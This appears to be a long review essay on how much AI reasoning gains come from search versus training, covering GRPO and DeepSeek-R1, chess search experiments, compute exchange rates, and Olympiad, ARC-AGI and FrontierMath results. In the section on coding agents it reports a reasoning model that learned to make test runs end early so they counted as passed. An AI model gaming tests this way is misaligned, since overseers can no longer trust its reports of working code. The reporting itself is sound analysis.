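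The claims that attracted the most attention include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a 1940s problem about operator algebras. According to reports after the release, mathematicians had not confirmed them. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but the group did not endorse the findings.

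*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's Lean library and compared their proofs with mathlib's. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs and 13% of mathlib's, the intermediate claims made the proof larger than it would have been without them. Proofs can also be shortened by proving a repeated piece once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening available this way, compared with 73% for mathlib's. These measurements concern the form of the proofs, so they don't show whether the statements are new or match the problems mathematicians had posed.

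Liu also reports two later claims. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, and released it as a Lean formalisation, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short note. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations without an external force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote, nobody had independently checked the second proof, and its numerical part was unpublished.

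Nobody could closely read 17 million lines of Lean, but if the kernel accepts the whole file, a reader needs to examine only the final statement, the definitions behind it and any extra axioms. This takes little work for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathlib already contains a short formal statement of it. The Navier–Stokes statement involves more choices, such as what counts as a smooth solution and which starting conditions to allow, so there are more ways it could differ from the intended problem without Lean detecting it.

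## Reasoning models: trying and revising in text

Nearly every one of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from a single agent answering a single prompt, so most of the trial and error probably took place in the model's chain of thought. Nothing forces a language model to drop a failing approach there and try another, and without special training it often continues from a wrong step to a wrong answer.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

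Developers usually teach this behaviour through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a rule or a test checks each answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 as examples. DeepSeek has described its training in the most detail.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, without examples of reasoning. The prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the right format, with equal weight.

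The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 follow the format, so the format reward cancels out. The average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets 3.87 and the others get −0.26. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

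Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. GRPO limits how much one update can change an answer's probability and adds a small penalty if the model drifts far from a recent copy of itself. GRPO needs no value network, because the group's average estimates how well the model does on that question.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. An answer in which the model makes an early mistake, finds it and corrects it therefore gets the same reward as one that was right from the first line. Training reinforces the correction along with the mistake, which probably explains how backtracking becomes more common.

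*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and that majority voting raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The answers also grew longer, and a set of ten reflective words, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", became five to seven times as common. In one answer from partway through training, the model stops while solving an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait", and goes back to the first line.

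The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek treats this as a sign that the model learns particular kinds of reflection at particular stages. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. Some of the late increase in "wait" may come from the higher limit.

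R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained it first on thousands of readable examples. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in Nature, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that the model scored only 59.0% on AIME after this training, which they attribute to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model scored 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero.

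### What OpenAI has said about o1

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. It also reported that accuracy improved both with more training and with more time spent thinking. OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm and showed users only summaries of the chain of thought.

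Many outsiders guessed that o1 ran a tree search guided by a process reward model. OpenAI had worked on such reward models, and Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, had helped create the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus. In December 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, suggested that o1's successor o3 searched over chains of thought, perhaps much as AlphaZero searches over moves.

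OpenAI's researchers gave a simpler account. Brown described o1 as a model trained to write a very long chain of thought, and objected to calling it a system. His colleague Nat McAleese called it "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said o3 came from more reinforcement learning.

R1 made this account more believable. It scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1, with no search program around it. DeepSeek had tried tree search and abandoned it. R1's score shows that a tree search isn't needed to explain o1's results, though o1 may still work differently. OpenAI's account covers only a single chain of thought, and some of OpenAI's products run several in parallel.

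### One chess model with two kinds of search

The best controlled comparison of a search program with search written as text comes from chess. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) gave the same language model both kinds of search. The model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned only from game data, so it can't hold a conversation. Given a position, it lists legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, then its choice of best move. It learned to make these estimates from those of Stockfish, a chess engine. It can also write the position that results from a move.

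For the external search, the researchers ran MCTS using the model. The model supplied the values and also did the work of a chess program: it listed the legal moves, produced the new positions and recognised the end of the game. If its output was malformed, the search avoided that branch.

| Simulations per move | Estimated rating | Gain over no search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | |
| 100 | 2,988 | 65 |
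| 250 | 3,088 | 165 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 234 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 286 |

Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings for the versions with search are not accurate. They estimated the ratings from a tournament that included Stockfish at several strengths, and took Stockfish's ratings from a list for blitz chess, but the model with MCTS is too slow to play at blitz speed. The ranking of the versions is more reliable than the ratings themselves.

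For the internal search, they trained the same model further on search trees written out as text. The prompt sets how many moves to consider in each position and how many levels deep to search. In a single response, the model writes out the positions, estimates the value of the last position in each line, and uses the minimax rule to work back to the first move. In one example, it at first rates a move to d6 highest. It then searches its three top-rated moves one step further and finds that only a capture on g6 wins.

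The written search also got stronger with a larger token budget. The model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions. However, the researchers stopped these games once one side was 12 pawns ahead, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. The results therefore don't show how well it finishes games.

The experiment shows that one network can search externally or internally, and that both methods improve with more run-time compute. It doesn't show which works better with equal compute. The external search used MCTS with a simulation budget, while the internal search followed minimax with a token budget and had extra training. The prompt also set the plan for the internal search, whereas a reasoning model's learned policy determines what it tries and when it stops.

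### Learning from written searches

Schultz and colleagues built on Stream of Search, a 2024 method by Gandhi and colleagues. It trains a small language model on Countdown puzzles, with the dead ends left in the training text. Suppose the numbers are 10, 6, 4 and 2 and the target is 24. A written search might go like this:

1. 10 + 6 = 16, which leaves 16, 4 and 2.
2. 16 + 4 = 20, which leaves 20 and 2. No operation on these gives 24.
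3. Return to 16, 4 and 2.
4. 4 × 2 = 8, and 16 + 8 = 24.

A model trained on searches like this solved about half of new puzzles, compared with about a quarter for the same model trained only on correct solutions. After further training on its own results, the search-trained model solved 36% of previously unsolved puzzles, including some that none of the search programs used to write its training data had solved.

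Meta's Searchformer, published the same year, first learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. Its developers then sampled many searches from the model and trained it on shorter ones that still found an optimal solution. The resulting model solved 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles optimally, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than A*.

Training a model to copy searches can also fail. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a general language model with 7 billion parameters on several kinds of chess data, followed by reinforcement learning. The model got worse when trained on one dataset, which contained ordinary-English descriptions of alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips lines which cannot change the result.

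The likely reason is that most of the text was stock phrases. After brief training on this dataset, a smaller model predicted 71% of the dataset's tokens with more than 99.5% confidence, compared with 29% for a dataset that listed only best moves. The model could learn little more about chess from tokens it already predicted so well. Schultz and colleagues' trees consist almost entirely of positions, moves and values, which may be why training on them worked.

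### Learning to backtrack from reward alone

Training for Stream of Search and Searchformer started with searches that a program had carried out. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn to search without training on any example searches.

In their setting, an agent searches a tree it can't see for a goal at the end of one branch. At each step it learns only which node it has reached and whether that node is a dead end or the goal. It can move down a branch or back up. It gets a reward only for reaching the goal, and the attempt ends if it repeats a move from the same node.

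The transformer learns to carry out a depth-first search using two attention heads. One tracks the branches already tried from the current node, and the other detects failures and sends the agent back up the tree. Training starts with trees one level deep, where the agent learns to leave a dead end and try another branch. On trees two levels deep, it learns to leave a node once all its branches have failed. It can then search deeper trees without having trained on them.

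If the goal is more likely to be in some branches and later rewards count for less, the agent also learns to try the likelier branches first. In a tree with two branches, one of which has a 90% chance of holding the goal, the agent needs 1.2 moves on average if it starts with that branch and 2.8 if it starts with the other.

The proof shows that reward alone can produce backtracking, but it covers a highly simplified transformer trained on material in an order the researchers chose. R1 may have acquired this behavior differently, because its base model had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning.

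### What the training adds

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it might make the model use its existing ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing coverage (whether at least one of many sampled answers is correct) before and after training.

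An invented example shows what coverage can reveal. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45% and the base model's is 11%. With 128 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the base model's average rises to 96%, while the trained model's stays at about 50% because it never solves B.

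Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning, using open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell.

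The base model was also fairly likely to write the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes good answers more likely without creating new ones. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 by training on its reasoning had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts.

One objection is that lucky guesses inflated the base models' coverage in maths. In 2025, Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if its reasoning was also right, and found that trained models then kept their lead at large numbers of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand, and found that the base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 hard problems that it got right. But these were grade-school problems, and the check included only a handful of cases from the difficult AIME problems. Guessing also can't easily explain the programming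 results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

Another objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia used a method they called ProRL to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where its base model had failed in every attempt. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result.

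Standard training has trouble with problems that the base model almost never solves. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 0.16% chance of containing a correct one, and without one every advantage is zero. Training on easier problems first could raise that chance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

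Other evidence supports Yue and colleagues, at least for some models. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained a maths version of Qwen2.5 with random rewards, and its score on MATH problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model could already do. The effect mostly disappeared in other model families, which is a reason for caution about Yue and colleagues' results too, since most of their models were from the Qwen2.5 family.

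Most plausibly, short training on one kind of problem mainly shifts probability among solutions the base model can already write, while longer and broader training can add some new ones. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the strongest reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google because these companies don't release the base models.

Training that makes good answers more likely is useful even if it creates no new ones. A right answer that appears once in 500 samples is of little use to someone who can't tell which sample is right. If training makes that answer appear half the time, it has in effect done the selection in advance.

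### A chain of thought compared with a search program

| | Search program | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| What to try next | A fixed formula decides | The model writes whatever seems promising |
| Record of past attempts | A stored tree | The text so far, up to a length limit |
| Judging an attempt | A scorer rates every option | The model may or may not check |
| Final choice | The highest score or most visits | The answer the model writes |
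| When to stop | The budget runs out or a solution appears | The model ends its reasoning |

A search program that expands every branch in turn is guaranteed to find any solution in its tree, given enough time. A model reasoning through a chain of thought has no such guarantee, because it can overlook an obvious option, return to an idea it has already rejected, or stop after the first answer that looks right.

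A chain of thought also has no separate objective at run time. During training, an outside program decided which answers were right. In use, the model can only judge its work with the same network that made any mistakes. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) lists unreliable self-verification among the recurring failures of language models. The difference from explicit search is smaller when the search program also gets its scores from the network, as in Schultz and colleagues' experiment. But the program still has to compare the scores and act on them, while a reasoning model can write that an approach is hopeless and then use it anyway.

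In exchange, the model can choose what to try. It can test a small case, restate the problem, work backward from the goal, or combine parts of two failed attempts, whereas tree searches over text usually allow only the next step in a solution. The model can also adjust its effort. Guo and colleagues point out that R1, unlike majority voting or MCTS, writes less on simple problems and more on hard ones, although it still sometimes reasons longer than necessary on easy questions.

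A model's written reasoning may not determine its answer. Dionisopoulos and colleagues first trained a model on single best chess moves, then used reinforcement learning. Its moves improved, but they often had little to do with the reasoning it had just written. The researchers suggest that the network had already selected a move and the text was an attempt to justify it, which fits the evidence of look-ahead in the activations of chess networks. When they first trained the model on whole lines of play instead, its reasoning mostly matched its moves and its final strength was similar.

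Counting words such as "wait" is therefore weak evidence of search. A stronger test would be to change an intermediate conclusion in the text and check whether the answer changes too.

### Agents that test and revise

R1 could not use tools, so it had to judge its attempts without outside help. A coding agent can run its attempts to check them. It reads the files, edits the program, runs the tests, reads the results and edits again. The loop is the same as in a chain of thought, except that some of the text now comes from files and test results instead of the model.

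Suppose an agent has to write a function that finds the median of a list. Its first version sorts the list and returns the middle element. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the function returns 3 instead of 2.5, so the test fails. The agent reads the result and changes the function to average the two middle elements when the list has an even length. It then runs the tests again, so it doesn't have to predict whether the new version works.

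Yang and colleagues present their hidden tree as an abstraction of this kind of task. The agent can't see the available paths in advance, so it has to discover them by acting and remember which ones failed. Running the program also takes the place of a world model, since the agent observes the real result of a change instead of predicting it.

Reinforcement learning can train the whole loop. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained o3 to use tools while reasoning and to decide when to use them. In programming contests, o3 sometimes wrote a simple but slow solution and compared its output with that of a faster one. This check, which nobody had programmed, gave the model a verifier for problems that came without one.

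The agent's feedback is only as reliable as the tests, and an agent that can edit files may be able to edit the tests too. In 2025, OpenAI reported that one of its reasoning models had learned during training to make some test runs end early, so that they counted as passed even though the program didn't work.

Backtracking can also be harder in a real environment. A chess program can return to an earlier position in its search because it hasn't actually played the moves. A coding agent can restore old files if it has saved them, but it can't take back an email it has sent or recover a deleted database that had no backup. It still has to predict the consequences of actions like these before taking them.

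## How much of the gain comes from search

Tree searches, repeated samples, long chains of thought and agents that test their work all use computation after training. One way to measure what that computation contributes is to estimate how much extra training would replace it.

### Exchange rates between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then let networks for the largest board play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. At equal playing strength, ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search. As a formula:

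search compute × (training compute)^1.2 ≈ constant

A player that searches 225 nodes per move is therefore about as strong as one that has 100 times the training but searches only one node. More training can't reduce the search any further, because a search needs at least one node.

Although the two factors are similar, a tenfold increase in training takes far more computation than a 15-fold increase in the search for one move. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

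Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the experiment for the research institute Epoch AI. They found that the amount of search needed to replace training depends on how strong the player already is. For weak players, it took about 40 times as much search to replace 10 times as much training, while for strong players, about 13 times as much search replaced 40 times as much training. In the last 500 rating points before perfect play, players could not improve with larger networks alone and needed more search.

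Villalobos and Atkinson also estimated how far other techniques can trade one kind of computation for the other before the exchange becomes very unfavourable.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in run-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search in Hex | 40 times | 40 times |
| Many samples with a cheap check | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| Many samples with an expensive check | 10 times | 28 times |
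| Smaller model trained on more data | 16 times | 5 times |
| Removing unimportant connections from a network | About 10 times | About 10 times |

The techniques in the two sampling rows use more compute at run time to reduce training compute, and those in the last two rows do the reverse. Villalobos and Atkinson saw the millionfold range only in programming problems and formal proofs, where a computer can check each attempt with little compute. Combining techniques usually gains less than their separate figures suggest, because they often fix the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also describes the tradeoff as limited to a certain span, often a few orders of magnitude.

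These estimates predate reasoning models, but a later comparison gives a similar rate. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares how many tokens models need to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One group of models needed 111,300 tokens, and models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, since models with less training compute usually have fewer parameters and so use less compute per token. The models may also have differed in how recently and how well their developers trained them.

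### When distilling a search pays

A developer who has a good search can run it for every query or distil it into a network once. Distillation pays when the number of queries N satisfies

N > D / (s − p)

Here D is the cost of distillation, s is the cost of answering one query by search, and p is the cost of answering it with the network. Suppose distillation costs $1 million, a search costs 50 cents and a network's answer costs 1 cent. The break-even point is about 2.04 million queries. A service with a million queries a day would reach it in just over two days, but a research group with 100 a day would need 56 years.

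If the developer runs the full search on n examples to create the training data, D is at least n·s, so the network must answer more queries than the search labelled (N > n) before it saves anything. For ChessBench's 530 million positions, the network would have to play about 13 million games of 40 moves each. The formula also assumes that the network's answers are as good as the search's, but the ChessBench network was 412 rating points weaker than its teacher.

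Developers can also reduce run-time compute without distillation. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes training a smaller model on more data than would be efficient if only training compute mattered, because each answer then takes less compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson predicted that companies would therefore sell models that use little computation per answer and give only a few users versions that use more. Google's Deep Think, which works on several ideas in parallel, followed this pattern in 2025. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), the version that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad takes hours on hard problems. The faster version that Google released to subscribers reached only the bronze standard on the same problems.

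### The Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. Between 2024 and 2026, the leading AI entries went from a formal tree search to models that write proofs in ordinary language.

| Year | System | Score | Method | Time or length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28/42 | Search in formal languages | Up to three days |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35/42 | Parallel reasoning in ordinary language | Within 4.5 hours |
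| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42/42 | Language model, details unclear | Within a set deadline |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42/42 | Chain of thought, no tools | Up to 256,000 tokens per solution |

Several things changed at once in the 2025 result. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, write that Deep Think explored and combined several solutions in parallel. Google had also trained it with new reinforcement learning methods, given it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and added general hints to its instructions. Deep Think scored 35 points, or 83%, while the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.5% on the same Olympiad, according to The Decoder. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, also found that the models it evaluated scored below 40%.

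The collected solutions and hints probably contributed little to this difference. The Decoder cites DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh as saying that a Deep Think system without the Olympiad material could still get the same score. The remaining explanations are the parallel reasoning, the new training and the longer thinking time, and Google hasn't published results that separate their effects. The Olympiad's graders confirmed that the answers were right but did not examine the system that produced them.

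Formal systems were still keeping pace in 2025. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) notes that OpenAI also scored 35 points that year, and Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, used a tree search. Both approaches therefore solved the same number of problems.

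In 2026, the Olympiad's organisers gave perfect scores to two Chinese systems, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0 from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote. The companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, and their systems had to answer by a deadline without human help, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). Only 7 of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. An investor, Deedy Das, reported perfect scores for four more models, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents based on Claude had graded those answers.

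The system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the most useful test for judging search, which Anthropic ran itself. The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem, without tools or scaffolding. A panel of three AI models accepted all 24 solutions. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave each full marks. One of the solutions came from a second attempt with less thinking, because the first had run out of tokens.

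Selection among many attempts can't explain this result, since nearly every attempt counted. If each attempt had a 90% chance of success, all 24 would succeed only 8% of the time. Anthropic ran the test and two of the three judges were its own models, so the result is less independent than the official scores. But it is strong evidence that a trained model can now achieve Olympiad results that once required a large external search.

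Some other reported scores do contain hidden selection. Cline, a company that makes coding tools, says in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) that it ran several attempts and kept the best score on each problem, which is best-of-n with a perfect verifier. With four attempts per problem, a model with a 50% chance of solving each one would appear to solve 94% of them. The advertised price also covers only the best run and leaves out the cost of the other attempts.

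The problems change every year, so exact comparisons are impossible. The score needed for a gold medal was 29 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. The 2024 system also needed its problems translated by hand.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a system can infer a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A search program built by one developer, Johan Land, briefly outscored large companies' models on this test.

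| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| Johan Land's search system | February 2026 | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% |

The jump from o3 to Land's system is a poor measure of search, because Land built on a much newer model. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, described his entry as a combination of many approaches based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and it cost about $39 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone had scored about 53% for about $2 per puzzle. A better estimate of what Land's program added is the gain over GPT-5.2 alone, which was 20 percentage points for about 20 times the cost. That gain isn't purely from search, because his program also changed how the model received and worked on the puzzles.

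Deep Think scored higher for about $14 per puzzle, but Google hasn't said how much of the score depended on its parallel reasoning.

General models then caught up without a program designed for these puzzles. Anthropic lists 72.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, nearly identical to Land's score, and 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) confirms 90.4% for Opus 5 at its maximum effort setting and 88.3% at the next setting tested. More thinking at run time therefore added only 2.1 points, although the difference might be larger between lower settings.

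All of these models write long chains of thought, so the later scores reflect search as well as learning. Improvements inside the model matched and then exceeded the gain from Land's external program. Developers could also have trained later models on similar puzzles, including ones that earlier search systems had solved, but outsiders can't check this.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult maths problems with answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 48% on Tier 4, the highest of any system evaluated until then. The paper's system is a workbench in which mathematicians direct AI agents that search the literature, run calculations and try to prove theorems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

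These scores are very weak evidence of how much search helps. Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark in June after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Astra was tested on the corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems. If some of the old answers were wrong, the earlier systems may have lost points for correct solutions. Astra was also a newer model than the one behind the co-mathematician.

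The co-mathematician's agents do much more than search for solutions. For example, they can find a paper that supplies a step the model didn't know. Measuring the agents' contribution would require giving the underlying model alone the same problems and the same amount of computation, and nobody appears to have done this. Without that test, the doubling of the score mainly shows how quickly the whole field advanced in four months.

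### Why the credit is hard to divide

Even a complete set of measurements can leave the credit unclear, because search in training and search at run time overlap. Suppose the same network design gets these scores:

| | No search at run time | Search at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without search | 20 | 50 |
| Trained on search results | 60 | 70 |

Run-time search adds 30 points to the first network but 10 to the second, because the second has already learned in training much of what the search would find. Search in training adds 40 points without run-time search and 20 with it. The two gains measured separately add up to 70 points, but using both kinds of search adds only 50.

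The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, splits such a gain by averaging each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Here it gives 20 points to run-time search and 30 to search in training. Any rule for splitting the gain needs all four scores. AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 rating points for run-time search are the difference between only the two entries in the bottom row. Hamrick and colleagues came closest to a full table, for MuZero, and found that search helped much more in training than afterwards.

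Outsiders usually see only a frontier language model's overall performance, not the separate contributions of search and learning. If developers trained the model on the output of search, as Wei and colleagues describe, the gain looks like ordinary learning in the finished model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes run-time computation used to serve customers from run-time computation used in training, and argues that the effects on AI governance depend on which grows.

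The gain from search is also hard to measure in products such as Deep Think because their sampling is undisclosed. A score that appears to come from one response can include a search of unknown size.

The program that connects a model to a task, called a harness, can also raise the model's score without searching. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, uses small interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by acting. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own methods of managing context, meaning what the model keeps from its earlier moves as the record grows. The 37-point difference is larger than Opus 5's entire score of 30.2% in July. Researchers who compare a bare model with a model in a harness could easily mistake a gain from better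 memory for a gain from search.

Tools can have an even larger effect. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 29.6% without tools and 83.0% when it could crop the image and run code. Cropping helps the model see the chart more clearly, which is a different benefit from comparing more answers. In another test, the model wrote programs that reproduce mechanical parts from drawings, and tools raised the overlap with the correct shape from 0.366 to 0.821. There the tools also let the model check and revise its attempts, so some of the improvement probably came from search.

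### Two views of what search adds

Noam Brown, who worked on Libratus and OpenAI's o1, has long argued that search provides gains that training can't practically match. In a 2024 talk, he said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. That is a far higher exchange rate between search and training than in Hex. Part of the reason may be that those poker programs started from a strategy for a simplified game, a much cruder policy than a modern neural network.

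His view also has good support from board games with strong networks. Schultz and colleagues' chess model already played very well without tree search, but adding it raised the model's rating by an estimated 286 points. The ratings of Braun's chess program levelled off as training continued, whether it searched 64 or 400 times per move, and Braun expects more training of the same kind to add only tens of points. Increasing the search from 10,000 to 100,000 times per move still added 137 points.

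The opposing view is that models learn in training most of what search provides. MuZero's policy played Atari games well without run-time search, and DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 without a search program. Opus 5's 24 Olympiad proofs are the best recent evidence for this view. Anthropic also tested teams of Opus 5 agents on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. A team of ten scored 93.6%, only 3.1 points more than the best single agent, though this removed about a third of the single agent's errors. The team was 5.9 times faster than a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, but it cost more.

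The agents in such a team share the work instead of competing to give the best answer, so this is only an indirect test of search. A score above 90% also leaves little room for improvement, so harder tasks would be a better test of whether a larger search helps.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a chain of thought counts as search. In Brown's work on o1, the model does the extra thinking itself, so a reasoning model that succeeds without a tree search supports both his argument for run-time compute and the argument for absorption. But it weakens the case for using a separate program to manage the search.

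The same model can still score much higher when it thinks more at run time. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult science and engineering tasks, Anthropic measured 44.4% for Opus 5 at its best setting and 25% at low effort, which used 64% fewer output tokens. But even at low effort, Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which scored 18.7%. More thinking can also lower scores. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Opus 5 did best at medium effort because it lost points for unrequested changes at the highest settings.

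In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows, and contrasted them with programs that rely on knowledge people build in by hand. The collected solutions and hints that Google gave Deep Think for the 2025 Olympiad were a small example of such knowledge, and if Ramasesh is right, the system did just as well without them.

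## Whether explicit search makes a system an idealised optimiser

An idealised optimiser chooses

a* = argmax over a of E[U(outcome of a)]

Here a ranges over every action open to the agent, E averages over the outcomes the agent predicts, and U is a fixed objective. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces work by Jessica Taylor, says that AI researchers often use this agent, the expected utility maximiser, as their model of an ideal one. It also describes a standard worry that such an agent, if it tries to make money on the stock market, might cause a crash because its objective doesn't mention crashes.

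A search program carries out a small version of this calculation, but it can resemble the ideal in some respects and not in others. A system that searches is therefore not necessarily a weaker copy of the ideal with the same dangers.

### Four properties

Researchers can check real systems for four properties of the ideal agent:

1. It stores its objective apart from its policy, so a developer can replace the objective and change the behaviour without retraining.
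2. It ranks options by their predicted consequences, so changing a prediction can change the ranking.
3. Its choices improve when it gets more run-time compute and nothing else.
4. It discovers options that exploit errors in its objective or world model, because it takes whatever scores highest.

| System | Replaceable objective | Ranks by consequences | Improves with run-time compute | Exploits errors |
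|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Partly | Yes | Yes, with shrinking gains | Partly |
| Model-predictive control | Yes | Yes | Until model errors dominate | Yes |
| Best-of-n | Yes, by changing the scorer | Rarely | Yes with an exact checker, otherwise up to a point | Yes, more as n grows |
| Verifier-guided search | Yes, by changing the verifier | Partly | Yes with an exact checker, otherwise up to a point | Yes with a learned verifier |
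| Reasoning models | Partly, through the prompt | Sometimes, in text | Usually, up to a point | Yes |

AlphaZero's objective is harder to replace than it looks. If a developer tried to make it lose at chess by reversing the result at the end of each game, the search would still usually stop long before the end and rely on the value network, which rates winning positions highly. The program would play to lose only when its search could reach the end of the game. By contrast, a developer can change the goal of a robot that plans toward a goal image just by replacing the image.

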